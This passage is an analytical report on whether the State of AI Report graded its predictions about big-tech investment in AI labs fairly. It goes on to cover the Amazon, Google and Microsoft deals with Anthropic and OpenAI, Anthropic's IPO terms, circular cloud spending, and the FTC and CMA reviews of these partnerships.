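Prediction 8 was that investors would put more than $100 million into "dedicated AI Alignment organisations", meaning groups that work on making AI systems do what people intend. Benaich graded this a hit because Anthropic had "raised up to $4B in Sept 2023", which was Amazon's commitment. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* supports the same grade with a $450 million round that Anthropic raised in May 2023, which avoids the uncertainty of "up to". Either investment counts only if Anthropic is a dedicated alignment organisation, which is doubtful because it sells AI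 models as well as doing alignment research.

Benaich graded prediction 2, on Nvidia, more strictly. Nvidia had invested in several AGI-focused companies, including Cohere, Inflection AI and Adept, but he gave the prediction only a partial because it had described one relationship. If predictions 3 and 8 became partials and prediction 2 became a hit, the 2022 list would have four hits, two partials and three misses. With half credit for partials, its score would fall from 61% to 56%.

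The State of AI Report defends grading its own predictions on the grounds that it publishes the reason for each verdict, so readers can dispute it. Its authors have not fully kept their promise never to edit a prediction's wording. In 2023, Benaich predicted that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running AI models. The following year's edition changed "acquires" to "acquires or builds" and counted the prediction as a hit, although the evidence it gave included no acquisition. The scorecard discloses the change, so readers can tell that the original prediction would have been harder to grade as a hit.

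## The investments that followed

On 27 October 2023, just after the prediction's deadline, Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion in Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have since announced at least five more investments of over $1 billion in AI labs. The six investments in the table add up to as much as $126 billion, and the smallest is twice the threshold that Benaich and Hogarth set in 2022.

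| Date | Investor and lab | Headline sum | Paid first | Condition for the rest | Purchases promised alongside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | Google, Anthropic | Up to $2B | – | – | At least $3B of cloud services |
| Nov 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic | $4B | – | – | – |
| Nov 2025 | Microsoft, Anthropic | Up to $5B | A portion by Feb 2026 | – | $30B of Azure |
| Feb 2026 | Amazon, OpenAI | $50B | $15B | "Certain conditions", by the end of 2028 | $100B of Amazon cloud over eight years, on top of $38B |
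| Spring 2026 | Google, Anthropic | Up to $40B | $10B | Revenue targets and terms in computing contracts | At least $121.3B by July 2033 |
| Apr 2026 | Amazon, Anthropic | Up to $25B | $5B | Computing-capacity milestones | At least $110B by April 2036 |

The largest is Amazon's $50 billion commitment to OpenAI. The two companies announced it jointly, along with OpenAI's promise to use two gigawatts of computing on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Committed $50 Billion to OpenAI* gives a 2028 deadline for the last $35 billion. OpenAI was already a large Amazon customer, and Chain Store Age reported that the companies expected to add $100 billion to their existing $38 billion contract.

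Microsoft invested in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* dates Microsoft's commitment to 18 November 2025, the same day Nvidia promised Anthropic up to $10 billion.

### How much the investors have paid

Anthropic had to describe its investors' terms when it prepared to sell shares to the public in late 2026. Those terms help explain why the table's two largest headline sums for Anthropic don't at first seem to match its filing.

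Fortune (2026) reported that Google committed in April to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, found only $30 billion in the filing, under an agreement signed in March: $10 billion that Google paid for non-voting shares, and up to $20 billion that Anthropic could request until December 2030. The other $10 billion probably went into Anthropic's May funding round. According to GIC (2026), a Singaporean state fund that also invests in Anthropic, that round included $15 billion that large cloud companies had promised earlier, $5 billion of it from Amazon.

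Amazon's figures fit the same explanation. It had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by 2024, and in April 2026 it added $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon to invest up to $25B in Anthropic* (2026). If Amazon invested another $5 billion in May, its total would reach the $18 billion that EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) cites from Amazon's quarterly report, and $15 billion of the promise would remain unpaid, which is the amount in Anthropic's filing.

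Google bought another $10 billion of Anthropic shares in November 2026, in a private sale alongside the company's public offering. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that this purchase counted toward Google's earlier $40 billion commitment, so adding the two would count the same money twice. Microsoft also took part. The known purchases by Google, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom leave about $2.5 billion of the $26 billion sale for Microsoft and two other chipmakers combined. It is unclear whether Microsoft's share counts toward its promise to invest up to $5 billion.

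At the offering price of $83 a share, these stakes were worth far more than the investors had paid for them:

| Investor | Paid in | Stake after the offering | Value at $83 a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $18B | 14.6% | About $161B |
| Google | About $33B | 13.4% | About $147B |

The figures come from Anthropic's final prospectus, as reported in Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (2026). Much of Amazon's gain comes from the terms of its early investments, which were loans convertible into shares. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) gives conversion prices of about $2.09 and $5.05 a share, so each dollar lent at the lower price converts into shares worth about $40. Amazon has not converted all of these loans. Converting the rest would raise its stake to 23.6%, but a contractual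 limit on its ownership prevents this unless Amazon waives the limit.

The shares held by Amazon and Google carry no vote on general matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic's seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the general vote, and a separate trust elects a majority of the board.

### Apple, Meta and the investors outside GAFAM

Apple does not seem to have made an investment that fits the prediction. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, found no Apple or Meta stake in Anthropic, and noted that Apple uses Google's Gemini model for Siri.

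Meta came closer in June 2025, when it paid a reported $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. The sum easily passes the threshold, but Scale's main business was preparing training data for other companies' models. Scale counts as an AGI company only on a generous reading of the term, though Benaich and Hogarth had also read it generously when they accepted Adept.

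Some other large deals may not fit the prediction's word "invests". In 2024, Microsoft, Google and Amazon each made a deal with an AI startup and gave its chief executive a senior job. Google paid $2.7 billion in its deal with the chatbot company Character.ai, according to press coverage cited by FTC staff. These deals mainly gave the larger companies people and technology, so they are closer to hiring or licensing than to investment.

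Nvidia and SoftBank each put $30 billion into the same OpenAI round as Amazon. Both investments went to an AGI company and exceeded $1 billion, but neither investor belongs to GAFAM. Nvidia is excluded largely because the acronym happens to leave it out, since it too invests in labs that spend heavily on its products.

### How circular spending works

Amazon's agreement with Anthropic in April 2026 shows how money moves in the circular spending that FTC staff described:

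1. Amazon pays Anthropic $5 billion for shares. Amazon records the shares as an asset, so the payment does not reduce its profit. Anthropic records $5 billion of new capital.
2. Anthropic promises to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses all the computing. No money moves until Amazon delivers the capacity, as Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, points out about Anthropic's cloud contracts.
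3. Anthropic pays its cloud bills as the capacity arrives. Amazon records the payments as revenue and Anthropic records them as a cost. Some of this money may be what Amazon invested.
4. When other investors pay a higher price for Anthropic's shares, Amazon raises the value of its own and reports the increase as a gain, although it has sold nothing.

If Anthropic spent the whole $5 billion on Amazon's cloud, Amazon would get its cash back, minus the cost of running the servers. It would also have a stake in Anthropic and $5 billion of revenue, without anyone outside the two companies having bought anything.

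The gains in the fourth step have become very large. Amazon recorded gains of $62.9 billion on its holdings in private companies between January and September 2026, and Lichtenberg attributes most of this to Anthropic. Such gains depend on estimates. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared the two companies' filings and found that their valuations of the same loans differed by $15.7 billion.

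If Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose the value of its shares and probably most of the unpaid $110 billion, because Anthropic would not have the money to pay it. Amazon would still own the data centres. One cloud company wrote in a document it gave the FTC that building for its partner carried limited risk, since it could resell the computing or use it internally. Amazon also has some protection on its older loans, $6.2 billion of which had not converted into shares at the end of June 2026. When these loans fall due, Amazon may recover what it is owed by withholding payments it owes Anthropic. Anthropic's other shareholders would have neither the data centres nor this right.

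The share of Anthropic's cloud spending that its cloud providers' own investments could cover has fallen since 2023. Amazon's first commitment to Anthropic was up to $4 billion, and Anthropic promised to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, so the investment could have covered all of it. Google's two investments in 2023 came to $2.55 billion, less than the $3 billion or more that Anthropic had promised to spend with Google. By contrast, the $18 billion that Amazon had invested by late 2026 could cover at most 16% of the $110 billion minimum. Even if Amazon invests the remaining $15 billion, the share rises only to 30%, and customers and other investors must supply the rest.

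Investing and buying are still linked, however. Amazon releases its remaining $15 billion in $5 billion installments as Anthropic meets targets for computing capacity under the companies' commercial agreements.

### What the regulators did

The FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships in January 2024, and published its staff study a year later. The FTC put the combined investment at more than $20 billion, with $13.75 billion from Microsoft, $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google, although part of this had only been promised.

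Staff found that the cloud companies had received significant ownership or profit rights, a share of the labs' revenue and, in some cases, exclusivity or a right to consult on decisions. Internal documents suggested that the investments and cloud contracts were connected, although at least one cloud company had publicly described them as separate. One company's list of reasons for its partnership began with the opportunity to win a large cloud commitment.

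The study also explained why a lab might find it hard to leave its cloud provider. Amazon and Google rent out their own AI chips only through their own clouds, so a lab that builds its software around those chips has to rewrite part of it to move. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving them 17 months later. The cloud companies, which were developing competing models, also learned about their partners' plans, finances and methods. One of the companies called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" into future computing needs.

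The FTC did not assess whether any of this was illegal. Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the study but dissented from its final section, on how the partnerships might affect competition. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions, and advised readers to "skip Section 5 of the Report, or read it with tremendous skepticism." But he shared the underlying concern, and wanted the FTC to make sure that large technology companies did not control AI developers in order to weaken future rivals. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, agreed with him and suggested that future work examine whether contracts between these companies could lead to AI products that restrict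 free speech.

Their objection applies to the forecasts, not to the contract terms, which staff took from the companies' own documents. Section 5 also mostly describes what "could" or "might" happen.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked at the same three partnerships under merger law and investigated none of them in depth. In September 2024, it found that Anthropic's British business was too small for Amazon's investment to fall within its powers. Two months later, it decided that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. Material influence is the lowest level of control that counts under British merger law. In March 2025, the CMA concluded that Microsoft did have material influence over OpenAI but had not gained a higher level of control. In all three cases, the CMA decided only whether it had jurisdiction, not whether the partnership was harmful.

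In the 2023 State of AI Report, Benaich predicted that the FTC or the CMA would investigate Microsoft's deal with OpenAI on competition grounds, and a year later he graded the prediction a hit. The CMA began asking for comments on the deal in December 2023, and the FTC began its study the following month. The CMA's inquiry fits the word "investigate" better, because the FTC was studying the market rather than building a case.

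### Whether the labs needed these deals

The argument for the partnerships, that labs could not otherwise have got enough money or computing, was strong in 2023 and 2024. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that training a leading model cost close to $1 billion and would soon cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Chips were so scarce in late 2023 that some developers waited months to rent them. At least one company in the FTC study wrote in internal documents that partnerships with cloud companies were an important way for labs to get the computing they needed to stay ahead.

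By 2026, the leading labs had more ways to get money and computing. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, of which about $50 billion came from investors other than the large cloud companies. It expected to keep about $117 billion from its public offering and the private sale alongside it. Labs could also buy computing from a cloud company without taking its investment. OpenAI (2025) announced its $38 billion contract with Amazon almost four months before Amazon agreed to invest. These alternatives weaken the argument for the later deals, but not completely. Outside investors may have been willing to fund the labs partly because the cloud companies had already secured chips for them.

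The most obvious drawback is Anthropic's dependence on the companies that invested in it. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Between January and September 2026, Anthropic earned about 44% of its revenue from sales through cloud companies' marketplaces, compared with 11% in 2023. The cloud companies take a fee on these sales and can see Anthropic's prices. Anthropic also warns that they may put their own computing needs first. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC study as the agency's chair, said in November 2026 that the investments created "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about. Suppliers also have contractual rights over Anthropic's financing, although Zinner notes that this doesn't prove they have used those rights to pressure the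 company.

Anthropic has avoided some of the technical lock-in that FTC staff described, because it runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD and manages them as a single pool. But it must pay the three cloud companies at least $276.2 billion in total, and it can end an agreement only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. Anthropic could move its work to another cloud, but it would still have to pay for the one it left. Its contracts with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, are more flexible, because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after an initial period that ends in early 2027.

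Critics also worry that these deals inflate the apparent demand for AI computing, because a cloud company's own investment can come back to it as revenue. Anthropic's accounts gave some support to this worry in the first half of 2025, when it spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure and had to cover the difference with investors' money. A year later, these costs had fallen to 55% of its revenue, or about $9 billion of $16.3 billion, so its customers were paying enough to cover them. Anthropic still reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, which is far too large to have come mainly from computing.

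Future demand is much less certain. Anthropic has signed commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is more than 27 times its annual revenue at the early 2026 pace. About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic's revenue has been growing quickly and must keep doing so for the company to pay these bills. It plans to spend part of the money from its public offering on computing, so its new shareholders carry some of the risk. Unlike Amazon and Google, most of them have no income from Anthropic's cloud spending to offset a loss.
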